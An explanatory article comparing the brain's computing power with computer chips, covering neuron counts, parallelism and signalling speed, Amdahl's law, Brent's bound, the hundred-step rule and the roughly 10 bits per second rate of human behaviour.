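# Estimating the brain's computing power from its parallelism and signalling speed

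## What is compared when a brain is set beside a chip?

Estimates of the brain's computing power are attempts to express what a human brain does in the units engineers use for computers, most often arithmetic operations per second. Such comparisons date from the early years of the electronic computer, and people who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence still use them as a rough guide to how much hardware a machine with human abilities would need. A brain has tens of billions of cells working at the same time, each able to send at most about a thousand signals a second. The parts of a computer chip go through billions of timing cycles a second, but for much of the history of computing a processor did only one or a few things in each cycle. In every such estimate, how far the brain's parallelism makes up for its slowness depends on what one counts.

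### How a neuron works

A neuron is a cell with branching input fibres, the dendrites, and an output fibre, the axon. The axon ends in many synapses, which are small junctions with other neurons. When a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, reaches a synapse, the axon's ending usually releases a chemical that slightly changes the receiving cell's voltage. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is a synaptic event. Excitatory synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire and inhibitory ones make it less likely, and the cell adds up these influences over a short window of time. If the total passes a threshold, the cell sends its own spike down its axon to all its synapses. Otherwise the voltage change dies away within a few milliseconds.

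A typical mammalian neuron has on the order of 1,000 inputs and as many outputs, according to the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018). The review *Emerging memristive neurons for neuromorphic computing and sensing* reports up to about 10,000 connections per neuron. Spikes are all roughly the same size, so neurons encode information in the timing of spikes and in the firing rate, which is the number of spikes per second, measured in hertz (Hz).

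Spikes in the axon are all-or-nothing, like digital signals, but dendrites sum their inputs continuously, and some neurons, including most of those in the retina, never spike and instead pass on a smoothly varying voltage. Neurons are also noisy. Nautilus puts the precision of a firing rate at 1 part in 100 at best, against about 1 in 4 billion for a 32-bit number. A downstream neuron can recover some precision by averaging its inputs. If 100 inputs carry the same signal with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, which improves the precision to about 1 part in 1,000. Some of the brain's parallelism may therefore serve to improve precision, in which case a count of busy neurons overstates how many different things they are computing.

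Even the number of neurons is less certain than the usual figure of 86 billion suggests. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the figure to a 2009 study of four male brains and calculated that four brains can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women used the same counting technique and found a range of 61 to 73 billion, and there is no clear explanation for the gap. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that about 16 billion neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, so an estimate that counts only the cortex starts about five times lower.

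The number of synapses is an even rougher estimate. Luo gets 100 trillion by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each. With 86 billion neurons and 10,000 connections each, the total is 860 trillion. The method in *On human nanoscale synaptome* would halve that to 430 trillion, because each synapse joins two neurons and the multiplication counts it twice.

### What a chip does in one clock cycle

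A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Engineers join a few of them into a logic gate, which combines ones and zeros by a simple rule, and join many gates into a circuit that adds or multiplies numbers. A regular electrical signal, the clock, keeps the circuits in step. At each tick they take in new values, and their outputs settle by the next tick. The interval between ticks is a clock cycle, and the clock speed is the number of cycles per second. At 2.4 gigahertz (2.4 billion cycles per second), a cycle lasts about 0.4 nanoseconds, long enough for light to travel about 12 centimetres.

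Modern AI chips are accelerators, which do many arithmetic operations at once. A current example is the MI455X, which the chipmaker AMD launched in July 2026. It has 256 processors and a peak clock speed of 2.4 gigahertz. According to the hardware publication Chips and Cheese, each processor has four units, each of which works on 32 numbers at a time and can start two instructions together. Each processor can therefore do 4 × 32 × 2 = 256 calculations per cycle, and the whole chip can do 65,536. If each calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it counts as two operations, and the total at peak clock speed is about 315 trillion operations per second, which is the chip's advertised peak for 32-bit numbers.

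The unit in that figure is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Separate circuits for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) reach much higher rates. AMD gives 5 quadrillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 40.3 quadrillion for a coarse 4-bit format, or roughly 2 million and 17 million operations per cycle. The chip's peak rates at the same clock speed therefore differ by a factor of about 128, depending on how precise the numbers have to be. The chip reaches these rates only if data arrive fast enough to keep every unit busy.

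Transistors are a poor counterpart to neurons, although both are the small parts from which the larger system is made. NVIDIA counts 336 billion transistors in its Rubin accelerator, about four times the number of neurons in a brain. But a transistor has three terminals, whereas a neuron has thousands of inputs and outputs. Arithmetic also takes many transistors working together. NVIDIA's specifications list a peak rate of 4 quadrillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, or about 12,000 operations per second for each transistor, although one transistor can switch billions of times a second. Nearly all the switching goes into the intermediate steps of operations, data storage and control.

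A closer counterpart to a neuron is a whole calculation, a weighted sum of many inputs followed by a test or a simple curve. The "neurons" in an artificial neural network are calculations of this kind. The chip uses the same arithmetic circuits for one after another, fetching new numbers each time, so no part of the chip belongs permanently to any one of them. In a brain, each neuron is a physical object that does its own summing and, as far as neuroscientists know, keeps much of its memory in the strengths of its synapses.

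| Quantity | Approximate figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a human brain | 86 billion (the data support 61 to 99 billion) | Goriely |
| Synapses | 100 trillion | Nautilus |
| Average firing rate | Around 1 Hz, uncertain by several times either way | Common rough estimate |
| Peak firing rate | 1,000 Hz | Nautilus |
| Conduction speed along nerve fibres | 0.5 to 100 metres per second, by type of fibre | Textbook range |
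| Clock speed, MI455X | 2.4 billion Hz | AMD |
| Arithmetic units, MI455X | 256 processors, each with four units 32 numbers wide | Chips and Cheese |
| Signal speed in wires | 150 to 200 million metres per second in cables; slower in the fine wires on a chip | Textbook range |
| Peak rate, MI455X | 5 quadrillion FLOP/s (16-bit); 40.3 quadrillion (4-bit) | AMD |

The clock is 2.4 million times faster than the peak firing rate and more than 2 billion times faster than the average one, so the choice between peak and average changes the result by a factor of about a thousand. It is also odd to compare a firing rate with a clock speed, because a clock ticks even when there is no work to do, while staying silent may be a neuron's correct response to its inputs.

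### Latency, throughput, work and depth

Suppose a bakery has an oven that holds 60 loaves and bakes them in half an hour. The latency, the time from start to finish for any one loaf, is 30 minutes. The throughput, the amount finished per unit of time, is 120 loaves an hour. Adding a second identical oven doubles the throughput but leaves the latency at 30 minutes.

People who compare brains with computers often set a throughput against a latency without saying so. In Nautilus, Luo describes the brain as 10 million times slower than a computer, because a personal computer does 10 billion arithmetic operations per second, whereas spikes and synapses limit the brain to about a thousand basic operations per second. The first number is the output of a whole machine, but the second is the pace of one neuron, or of a chain in which each neuron waits for the one before. That pace is limited because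 the fastest chemical synapse takes about a millisecond to pass on a signal. Luo goes on to explain how the brain compensates by working in parallel, and notes that electrical synapses and events inside a dendrite can pass signals faster than this. His ratio is a fair comparison of component speeds, but it doesn't measure how much the brain and the computer get done.

The same distinction applies to the task itself. Computer scientists describe a computation by its work, the total number of operations, and its depth, the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, introduce the idea with the adding of a list of numbers. Take eight of them. Someone who keeps a running total does seven additions, each of which has to wait for the last, so both the work and the depth are seven. The alternative is to add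 in pairs:

- Round 1: four additions turn eight numbers into four.
- Round 2: two additions turn four numbers into two.
- Round 3: one addition gives the total.

The work is still seven, but the depth has fallen to three. Blelloch and Maggs call the ratio of work to depth the parallelism of the method, here 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. One adding circuit takes seven steps, two take four, and four take three. A thousand circuits also take three, because each round needs the results of the one before. In general, if W is the work, D the depth and p the number of processors, the method takes at least W/p steps and at least D steps. With good scheduling, and ignoring the time spent moving data, it need not take more than W/p + D.

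For long lists the difference becomes very large. Adding a million numbers takes 999,999 additions but only 20 parallel rounds. Other tasks, such as a long simulation in which each state depends on the one before, have no known shortcut of this kind.

What counts as one step also differs between the two machines. A neuron with 1,000 inputs seems to combine them in its membrane in a single physical step. A chip that adds numbers two at a time needs ten rounds to compute the same sum, even if it has hundreds of adding circuits. A chain of ten neurons may therefore correspond to many more than ten steps on a chip, though each chip step is far shorter.

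### Von Neumann's comparison

The mathematician John von Neumann worked through most of these points when computers still ran on vacuum tubes. Yale University invited him to give its Silliman Lectures in the spring of 1956, but he was too ill to give them. His unfinished manuscript was published posthumously in May 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain* (MacTutor, *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*).

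Von Neumann began with the spike, whose presence can stand for a 1 and its absence for a 0. This gave the nervous system what he called "a prima facie digital character" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Von Neumann on the brain*, 2015), so he could treat the neuron as a switching component and compare it with the tubes and transistors of his day. A signal crosses a synapse in a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron then needs about fifteen thousandths of a second before it can respond normally again. He considered this longer interval the more meaningful measure of speed. Tubes and transistors recovered in between a ten-millionth and a millionth of a second, which by his reckoning made them 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

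Neurons, however, had the advantage in size. He estimated that about a litre of brain held 10 billion neurons, while each component of a computer took up 10 to 100 cubic centimetres, including the space around it. By this estimate neurons were 100 million to a billion times smaller, and he found the same range when he compared the heat that each part gives off. Dividing the advantage in size by the disadvantage in speed, he concluded that brain tissue could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary actions per second as the same volume of machinery.

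From these ratios he concluded that an efficient brain should be highly parallel and an efficient computer more serial, because small, slow parts suit a machine that processes many items simultaneously, while large, fast parts suit one that does things in succession. He immediately qualified the factor of 10,000, however, because it assumes that parallel and serial operation are freely interchangeable. Some operations need the results of others, so a serial procedure may be impossible to run in parallel, or may need a different method. Converting a parallel procedure to a serial one also takes more memory, because the machine has to store early results while it computes the later ones.

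Later in the book he questioned whether neurons were the right unit to count. If a neuron responds to particular combinations of its inputs, synapses may be the better unit, which he thought could raise the number of active parts by a factor of 10 to 100. He also noted that nerves which signal by firing rate, typically at 50 to 200 pulses per second, can convey a value to only two or three decimal digits. Computers of the time used ten or twelve digits because errors build up over a long chain of calculations. He reasoned that the brain is too imprecise for such chains, so its methods must use fewer successive steps than ordinary mathematics. His example was the retina, which reorganises an image through three successive synapses.

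In their introduction to the second edition of von Neumann's book, the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland called the brain "a massively parallel analog machine". Understanding Society compares this passage with von Neumann's own words. "Parallel" is a fair summary of his view, but "analog" goes further than he did, since he thought the nervous system was probably mostly digital, with analog processes mixed in.

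His account of computers is more out of date than his account of the brain. The large machines he knew had at most about 30,000 active components. An accelerator that does 2 million operations in a cycle is a parallel machine, and its clock cycle is tens of millions of times shorter than his estimate of a neuron's recovery time. His warning that some operations must wait for others still applies, because the task determines which ones must wait, regardless of how many parts the machine has or how fast they are.

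### Three questions that get confused

A machine with one arithmetic unit that does a billion operations per second has the same peak throughput as a machine with a million units that each do a thousand. Both finish a million independent operations in a thousandth of a second. But if there are 1,000 operations and each needs the result of the previous one, the single fast unit finishes in a millionth of a second, while the million slow ones take one second.

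The amount of computing a brain does can be measured as work or as work per second, and on that measure the brain and the chip are equal. An estimate in FLOP/s is a measure of this kind, and it requires a rule for converting spikes and synaptic events into arithmetic.

Latency limits how fast a single train of thought can run. It depends on how many steps must happen in sequence and how long each takes, including the time signals spend in transit. Extra processing units help only while there are operations ready for them to do.

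How much hardware the job needs depends on the other two answers and on the deadline. The machine with one unit can do the work of a million slow ones because it reuses the same circuit, but it has to store the intermediate values and fetch them each time. The number of neurons therefore does not determine the number of arithmetic units needed, and a chip with enough FLOP/s may still lack the memory or memory bandwidth to do the same work in the same time.

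## What does Amdahl's law say, and does the brain break it?

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much faster a task runs when several processors share it. It is usually taken to show that adding processors soon stops helping if even a small part of the work can't be shared. Yet a brain, with tens of billions of slow neurons working in parallel, recognises a face in a fraction of a second. This led at least one computer designer to doubt that the law applied to intelligence.

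The formula comes from adding up running times. Suppose a task takes one unit of time on one processor. Let s be the serial fraction, the share of that time that goes into work only one processor can do. The other 1 − s divides evenly among N processors. The serial part still takes s, and the rest now takes (1 − s)/N. The speedup S is the old running time divided by the new one:

S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

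As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/s. If 5% of a task is serial, the speedup stays below 20 times however many processors are used. The task runs 6.9 times faster with 10 processors, 16.8 times faster with 100 and 19.6 times faster with 1,000.

With as many processors as a brain has neurons, roughly 10^11, a far smaller serial fraction matters. If one millionth of the task is serial, the speedup is 999,990, about what a million processors would achieve on a task with no serial part. On average, only one in 100,000 of the processors is busy. To get half of the ideal speedup, the serial fraction s has to be about 1/N, or one part in a hundred billion.

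### Amdahl's argument in 1967

Gene Amdahl designed IBM's System/360 computers. In 1967 IBM asked him to give a conference talk comparing a very fast single processor with the Illiac IV, a proposed machine in which one control unit would drive many arithmetic units. The published version, *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, starts with records showing that for about ten years, 40% of the instructions in production runs had gone into "data management housekeeping", which means organising and moving data rather than calculating with it.

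Amdahl thought this work was sequential by nature. He thought a single-purpose machine might halve its share, but considered a cut to a third highly improbable. He concluded that the ceiling was five to seven times the speed of sequential processing. His figures are close to 1/s. Half of 40% is 20%, which gives a ceiling of 5, and a third of 40% is about 13%, which gives 7.5.

Amdahl also noted that real physical simulations have irregular boundaries and uneven materials, and that some effects spread faster than others. He estimated that such complications slow a parallel machine by a further factor of roughly 3 to 10 compared with its performance on a textbook problem. He thought real programs would probably have 25% housekeeping, with 10% of the problem's operations forced to run in sequence. If the two add up to a serial fraction of 35%, the formula gives a speedup of only 2.7 for 32 arithmetic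 units.

Amdahl's case rested partly on cost. A survey of computers had found that performance rose with the square of cost, so twice the hardware in one machine should give four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware and give only 1.8 times the performance.

The formula does not appear in the paper, which has three pages, one graph and no equations. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled that he presented a formula in the talk but neither published nor kept his figures, and that he never called it a law. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), Willis Ware printed the formula three years later in a report for the research organisation RAND and called it "Amdahl's law".

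HPCwire reports that in his talk Amdahl expected the operating system to take 25 to 45 percent of the Illiac IV's processor cycles, and concluded that 64 processors would make the machine only two to four times faster. The formula gives a speedup of 3.8 at 25 percent and 2.2 at 45 percent. Amdahl remembered 16 arithmetic units rather than 64, which lowers the speedups only to 3.4 and 2.1 because so much of the work is serial. In his 2007 article he also considered a generous case, with 256 units and a program that was 99.44% parallel, a figure he took from the advertised purity of Ivory soap. The formula then gives a speedup of about 105.

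By Amdahl's account, nobody at the conference challenged the formula, though some thought he had assumed too little parallelism. Most later argument has also been about the size of s.

### Bigger machines, bigger problems

The best-known reply came from Gustafson (1988) at Sandia National Laboratories. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported results from a hypercube, a network of 1,024 processors. Gustafson put the serial fraction of three practical programs at 0.4 to 0.8 percent, which would limit their speedups to about 110 to 200 under Amdahl's formula. He reported speedups of 1,021 for calculating stresses in a beam, 1,020 for simulating surface waves and 1,016 for simulating an unstable fluid flow.

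His explanation was that people rarely buy a bigger machine to run the same problem. They use a finer grid or more time steps, until the run again takes about as long as they are willing to wait. Loading the program and other serial chores take about as long as before, while the parallel part grows with the machine. He therefore held the running time fixed instead of the problem. Let s′ be the share of time that the parallel machine spends on serial work. One processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N to do the same enlarged job, so the scaled speedup, which Gustafson credited to his colleague Edwin Barsis, is:

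S = N − (N − 1)s′

With 1,024 processors and s′ at 0.4%, this comes to 1,020.

The two formulas are consistent, because they use serial shares from different runs. Gustafson's 0.4% is a share of the time on 1,024 processors. If the enlarged job ran on one processor, a run labelled "hypothetical" in his diagram, the parallel part would take 1,024 times longer and the serial part would take the same time. The serial share would then be about 4 parts in a million, and putting that figure into Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 1,020. Gustafson had found problems with a very small s and a reason to expect s to shrink as machines grow, but not an exception to Amdahl's arithmetic.

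Weather forecasting shows why both measures are useful. Wolfe (2015) pointed out in *Compilers and More* that a daily forecast has a time limit of two to four hours, and that forecasters use a faster computer to make a more precise forecast in that time. Amdahl's version is the relevant one for users who have a fixed job and want it finished sooner. Brains often seem closer to the forecasters' case. Extra cells in a retina can give a finer image, but there is no reason to expect the image to arrive earlier.

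Wolfe also noted that the law can be too optimistic, because it ignores the time processors spend starting, coordinating and exchanging data. The computer scientist János Végh counts such delays as serial time when he applies the law to brain simulations. Wolfe added that the law can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that only the number of processors changes. Each new processor usually brings its own fast memory. Once a problem's data fit into that memory, processors can get them ten times faster than from main memory, and N processors may then be more than N times faster than one. A larger brain, with more synapses, likewise seems to gain memory along with processing units.

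When Amdahl heard that someone had disproved his law with a network of computers that each loaded their own data, he replied that the law merely described the Illiac IV, which had only one control unit. On such a network, the housekeeping could run in parallel too.

### Slow neurons and the Connection Machine

As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Danny Hillis found that the computers used for artificial intelligence were thousands of times too slow. The experts he met believed Amdahl had proved that adding processors would become ever less efficient. In a 2016 Web of Stories interview, *Neurobiology and fast computing*, he recalled that neuroscience had left him unconvinced. Neurons take milliseconds to fire, which is very slow compared with transistors, yet people recognise faces far faster than the computers of the time could. He concluded that billions of neurons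 must work on the problem at once. He thought that even if the law held for general computing, it could not rule out a parallel machine for this kind of task.

In his doctoral thesis, *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1985) estimated that the brain has 10 billion neurons, each switching at most 1,000 times a second, for a total of 10^13 events per second. A large computer might have a billion transistors, each switching up to a billion times a second, for a total of 10^18. By this count, the computer should have been 100,000 times more powerful than the brain (the thesis gives 10,000, apparently a slip). Yet he judged that the fastest computers of the time would need days to describe a simple picture in one sentence, which a person can do almost at once.

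Hillis blamed idle hardware. Nearly all the transistors were in the memory, idle until the processor accessed them, and the processor took up only two or three percent of the silicon. He put the actual number of events at less than a tenth of one percent of the theoretical total. By his own figures, this can't be the whole explanation, because a tenth of one percent of 10^18 is still 100 times the brain's total. The remaining gap has to come from what each event accomplishes and how the program uses it. Hillis acknowledged that nobody yet fully understood the algorithms of thinking.

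His remedy was to give every small piece of data its own small processor. He thought this could work because particular calculations divided well and because the brain was, in his words, an "existence proof". One of his examples was finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 10,000 points with about 100 links each. Every point has its own processor. The starting point takes the label 0, its neighbours take 1, their unlabelled neighbours take 2, and so on until the destination has a label. Almost any two points in such a network are at most three links apart, so the method needs about six steps if a point can read all its neighbours' labels in one step. A direct translation for a serial computer went through its inner loop several million times, and a test run took about an hour.

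The prototype had 65,536 cells, each with a tiny processor and 4,096 bits of memory. Hillis also had a reason from physics for building it. In *New Computer Architectures and Their Relationship to Physics*, he calculated that a signal would take about a nanosecond to cross a supercomputer the size of a six-inch cube. Serial machines could therefore speed up by a factor of less than 100, which was too little for the problems he had in mind.

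He worked out why the warnings had been wrong only after building the machine. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, he gives much the same reason as Gustafson, that critics had assumed a bigger machine would solve exactly the same problem, whereas its users brought bigger problems with more data. In Web of Stories' *Connection Machine and MapReduce paradigm*, he adds that critics had imagined giving each processor a different part of the program, and a program can be divided in only a limited number of ways. His programmers instead divided the data and did the same thing to every piece.

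His example is counting how many numbers in a list are greater than five. With 65,536 numbers and as many processors, all the tests happen in one step. Adding up the results in pairs takes another 16 steps, for a total of 17. One processor would need 65,536 tests and 65,535 additions, so the speedup is about 7,700. This is less than the number of processors because the number with anything to add halves with each step.

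Hillis concluded that Amdahl's law "turned out not to be a law at all". Robert Schreiber, a computer scientist at Hewlett Packard, called it "a law that gets broken all the time" in *A few bad ideas on the way to the triumph of parallel computing*. But he also wrote that the 1/s limit follows directly from having serial work. The mistake was expecting s to stay large in the programs people wanted to run.

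Hillis was right to build a parallel machine, but the brain didn't give him a reliable idea of how large it had to be. He later said the Connection Machine was still thousands of times too slow to make neural networks really work, and he put his error at "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million".

### What the brain's example can prove

A blog post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, applies the same reasoning to hardware for AI. A large number of parallel processors will help much only if intelligence is a task that divides well, rather than a strongly serial one. If it does divide well, the post concludes, the hardware for AI "is basically here". The post's main evidence that it does is the brain's enormous parallelism. It adds that vision, search and statistics, all useful in AI, also suit parallel chips.

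The conclusion also depends on the total amount of work, because a task can divide perfectly among processors and still be far too large for the ones available. For this, the post relies on the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who supervised Hillis at MIT and maintained that existing machines were already powerful enough. Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, a companion post whose title stands for "human equivalent processing power", uses a top-end personal computer of the time to represent Minsky's view. That figure may be right, but the brain's parallelism is not evidence for it.

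It is also hard to say what breaking the law would mean for a brain. The serial fraction depends on the task and how it is done, and speedup is measured against the running time on one processor. No such time exists for a neuron, because a single neuron can't recognise a face however long it has. It can't do other neurons' jobs one after another or store their results. A brain therefore has no measured speedup to compare with the law's limit of 1/s.

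The baseline could be an imaginary processor that imitates the neurons one at a time, taking one step per update. Suppose, for illustration, that recognising a face takes 100 billion updates in a chain 100 steps deep. (*Computing with structured connectionist networks* proposes a "hundred-step rule" for what brains do quickly.) The single processor needs 100 billion steps and an unlimited number of processors needs 100, so the greatest possible speedup is a billion. In Amdahl's formula, s is then one in a billion, the depth divided by the work. The brain obeys the law in this example, and must in any other, because s and the speedup are calculated from the same two numbers.

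We know from the brain that faces can be recognised in a short chain of steps, because its parts need a millisecond or more per step and could not finish a long chain in time. A serial fraction of 40%, like the one in Amdahl's production runs, is therefore not inherent in recognising faces. But this evidence covers only what brains do quickly. Hillis noted that computers far outmatched people at adding columns of numbers, and we can infer little about tasks of that kind from the brain's speed at recognising faces.

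It also doesn't follow that every method of recognising faces must be parallel. A million slow clerks could look up a name in an alphabetical directory of a million entries in one step, with each clerk checking one entry. A single clerk could instead open the directory in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat with the half that's left. That takes about 20 checks, each depending on the result of the one before. Someone who had seen only the million clerks might think the task needed a million checks.

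The brain could resemble the crowd, since slow parts may have to do extra work to keep their chains short. It could also be doing close to the least work possible. We can't tell which from its speed and parallelism alone, so we can't use them to determine how much computing a different machine would need.

### Brent's bound

Amdahl's formula divides a task into a part that only one processor can do and a part that all of them can share. Real tasks also have stages that can use a few processors or a few thousand, as in the shrinking rounds of addition. Describing a task by its work W and depth D handles such stages better. As with the lists of additions, N processors need at least W/N steps and at least D steps to finish the task.

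The mathematician Richard Brent proved the matching upper limit, W/N + D, in his 1974 paper *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*. He considered a computation of W operations that takes D steps when there are always enough processors. N processors work through the operations ready at each step in batches of N, and at worst the last batch is nearly empty. Each batch takes the time of one step, so the total is at most D + (W − D)/N steps, which is never more than W/N + D. The running time on N processors is therefore at least the larger of W/N and D and at most their sum, and these two limits differ by at most a factor of two.

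For the invented face-recognition task, with 100 billion updates and a depth of 100, the limits are:

| Processors | At least (steps) | At most (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000,000 | 100,000,100 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 200 |
| 100 billion | 100 | 101 |

The running time depends mainly on the amount of work up to about a billion processors, and mainly on the depth beyond that. Using a hundred times as many processors would then cut the time by less than half. If each step takes a neuron one millisecond, the task takes about a tenth of a second. A thousand fast processors that each did an update in a nanosecond would finish in about the same time, and a single one would take 100 seconds. A nanosecond is an optimistic estimate for an update that combines thousands of inputs, and Brent ignored the time needed to fetch data and pass results between processors.

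A serial machine can always imitate a parallel one, given enough time and memory. It stores the current state of every unit, calculates each unit's next state from the stored values, and moves to the next step only after it has done this for all of them. It gets the same answer, and the number of operations it performs is the parallel machine's total plus those needed to keep track of the states.

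Running a serial computation on parallel processors is not guaranteed to save any time. If the operations form a single chain, each depending on the one before, the only way to finish sooner is to find a different method with a shorter chain. Sometimes such a method exists. Brent proved that a formula with n quantities, each appearing once and joined by addition, multiplication and division, can be rearranged so that N processors can evaluate it in at most 4 log₂ n + 10(n − 1)/N steps, however deeply its brackets are nested. For a million quantities and a million processors, that is about 90 steps, whereas the original formula might need a chain of 999,999. The rearranged formula can require up to ten times as many operations. Nobody has proved whether every problem that a serial machine can solve in a reasonable time also has a fast parallel method, and most computer scientists suspect that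 some do not.

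## How many steps in a row can a brain take in the time of a thought?

A person can recognise a familiar object in about half a second, and a neuron needs several milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If recognition takes 500 milliseconds and each neuron takes 5, at most 100 neurons can respond one after another in that time, so the brain can't be running a program with thousands of successive steps. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard drew attention to this limit in 1982, and it became known as the hundred-step rule.

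The number of steps depends on the time allowed for each neuron. At one millisecond, the time the fastest chemical synapse takes to pass on a signal, the chain could have 500 steps. At 15 milliseconds, von Neumann's figure for a neuron's recovery, it could have 33. "A hundred" is a round number for anything from a few dozen to a few hundred steps.

### Spotting an animal in 150 milliseconds

Reaction times make recognition look slower than it is, because they include the time needed to plan and make a movement. Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, avoided this problem by recording the brain's electrical activity while people did the task. Participants saw each new photograph for 20 milliseconds and had to respond only if it contained an animal. Averaging the recordings over many trials removes most of the activity unrelated to the picture.

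The participants were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds. The averaged signals for the two kinds of picture separated much earlier, about 150 milliseconds after the photograph appeared, when a negative voltage developed at the front of the head on trials without an animal. Thorpe and his colleagues concluded that the visual processing needed for the task can finish in under 150 milliseconds.

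At 5 milliseconds per neuron, that is enough time for 30 steps. The real number is probably lower, since the eye's receptors take time to react to light and the signals take time to travel. A signal passes through many stages between the retina and the part of the cortex where neurons respond to whole objects. The researchers argued that it must go through them essentially once, in the forward direction, because later stages have little time to send results back to earlier ones.

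Eye-movement experiments make it less likely that a difference in voltage reflects something simpler than recognising an animal, such as a difference in colour or texture between the two sets of photographs. People can move their eyes in response to an animal in as little as 120 milliseconds, and simple differences between the images don't account for that speed.

Practice doesn't seem to shorten the chain of steps. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks, then found that they categorised completely new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones. The researchers inferred that the visual system has stages that can't be compressed. But much of the 150 milliseconds could also consist of delays that training can't change, such as travel time along nerve fibres,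 in which case fewer stages could produce the same result.

### Wide steps and long thoughts

The rule limits the number of steps in a row, but not how much happens in each step. Thirty steps contain 30 million neuron updates if a million neurons take part in each, and 30 billion if a billion do. If a chip needs ten rounds of addition to sum a neuron's 1,000 inputs, 30 neurons in a row could correspond to 300 rounds on the chip, not counting anything more complicated that happens inside the dendrites.

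The limit on steps in a row also applies only to the time of a single thought. Someone who thinks about a problem for an hour can feed the result of each quick pass into the next, many thousands of times.

| Time available | Steps at 15 ms | Steps at 5 ms | Steps at 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 milliseconds (telling an animal from no animal) | 10 | 30 | 150 |
| 445 milliseconds (responding to it) | 30 | 89 | 445 |
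| 1 minute | 4,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 hour | 240,000 | 720,000 | 3.6 million |

If each step takes 5 milliseconds, a brain can take about 11.5 million steps in a row in a 16-hour waking day. A 2.4-gigahertz chip goes through that many clock cycles in 4.8 milliseconds, though it would need more than one cycle to do what a neuron does in one step.

A long chain of steps works only if each result lasts until the next pass needs it. People doing long division write the digits down, which preserves each result. Writing them down also keeps small errors from building up, because people can still read a slightly wobbly 7 as a 7.

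### Ten bits per second

Measurements of behaviour suggest that these longer chains advance slowly. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Their first example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, which each carry more information.

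Slow fingers can't be the whole reason, because tasks that separate perception from movement give similar figures. The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* describes Tommy Cherry's January 2023 record for solving a Rubik's Cube blindfolded, 12.78 seconds. He spent about 5.5 of those seconds inspecting the cube before he covered his eyes. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who studied a shuffled pack of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order five minutes later took in about 18 bits per second. In laboratory tests where people press the key that matches a flashing lamp, the rate is about 5 bits per second.

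The highest figures in Zheng and Meister's table are 28 to 45 bits per second for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "about 10" is accurate to within a factor of about five. They consider that good enough because the ratio they want to explain, between sensory input and behavioural output, is around 100 million. They base that ratio on the cones, the eye's colour receptors. A single cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion.

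The size of that gap depends on where one measures the input. The retina compresses the image before sending it on, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits per second or less. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10 million bits per second for the nerve's actual traffic. Using that figure, the ratio falls a hundredfold to a million, which is still enormous.

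The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious output signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting those would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. He and Andrew Pruszynski later made the objection in a published comment.

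The disagreement comes from how Zheng and Meister define the rate. The amount of information in a movement depends on how finely one measures it, so measuring a finger's position in microns gives more bits than measuring it in centimetres. Zheng and Meister therefore choose a task and count only the differences that matter to it. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out in a discussion of brain implants, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, while pressing the same key a little harder doesn't. The count also leaves out the muscle control that keeps the typist upright and guides each finger to its key. Sauerbrei is right that the nervous system handles much more than this, but Zheng and Meister are still right about the rate at which people make choices that affect a task.

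Neither figure measures how much computing the brain does. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys roughly 5 bits, whether the player thought for a second or for an hour. Zheng and Meister give a similar case from AI. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, uses 650,000 artificial neurons to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, extracting 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. A machine that matched people's 10 bits per second could therefore need almost any amount of computing per bit.

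### One thing at a time

Zheng and Meister trace much of the gap to a change from parallel to serial processing. The retina sends a million signals at once, and about 10,000 similar modules in the first visual area of the cortex process them in parallel. But deliberate thought seems to handle one thing at a time. People given two tasks in quick succession reliably delay the second until they have dealt with the first. At a party they follow one conversation, though their ears take in all of them. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves in turn.

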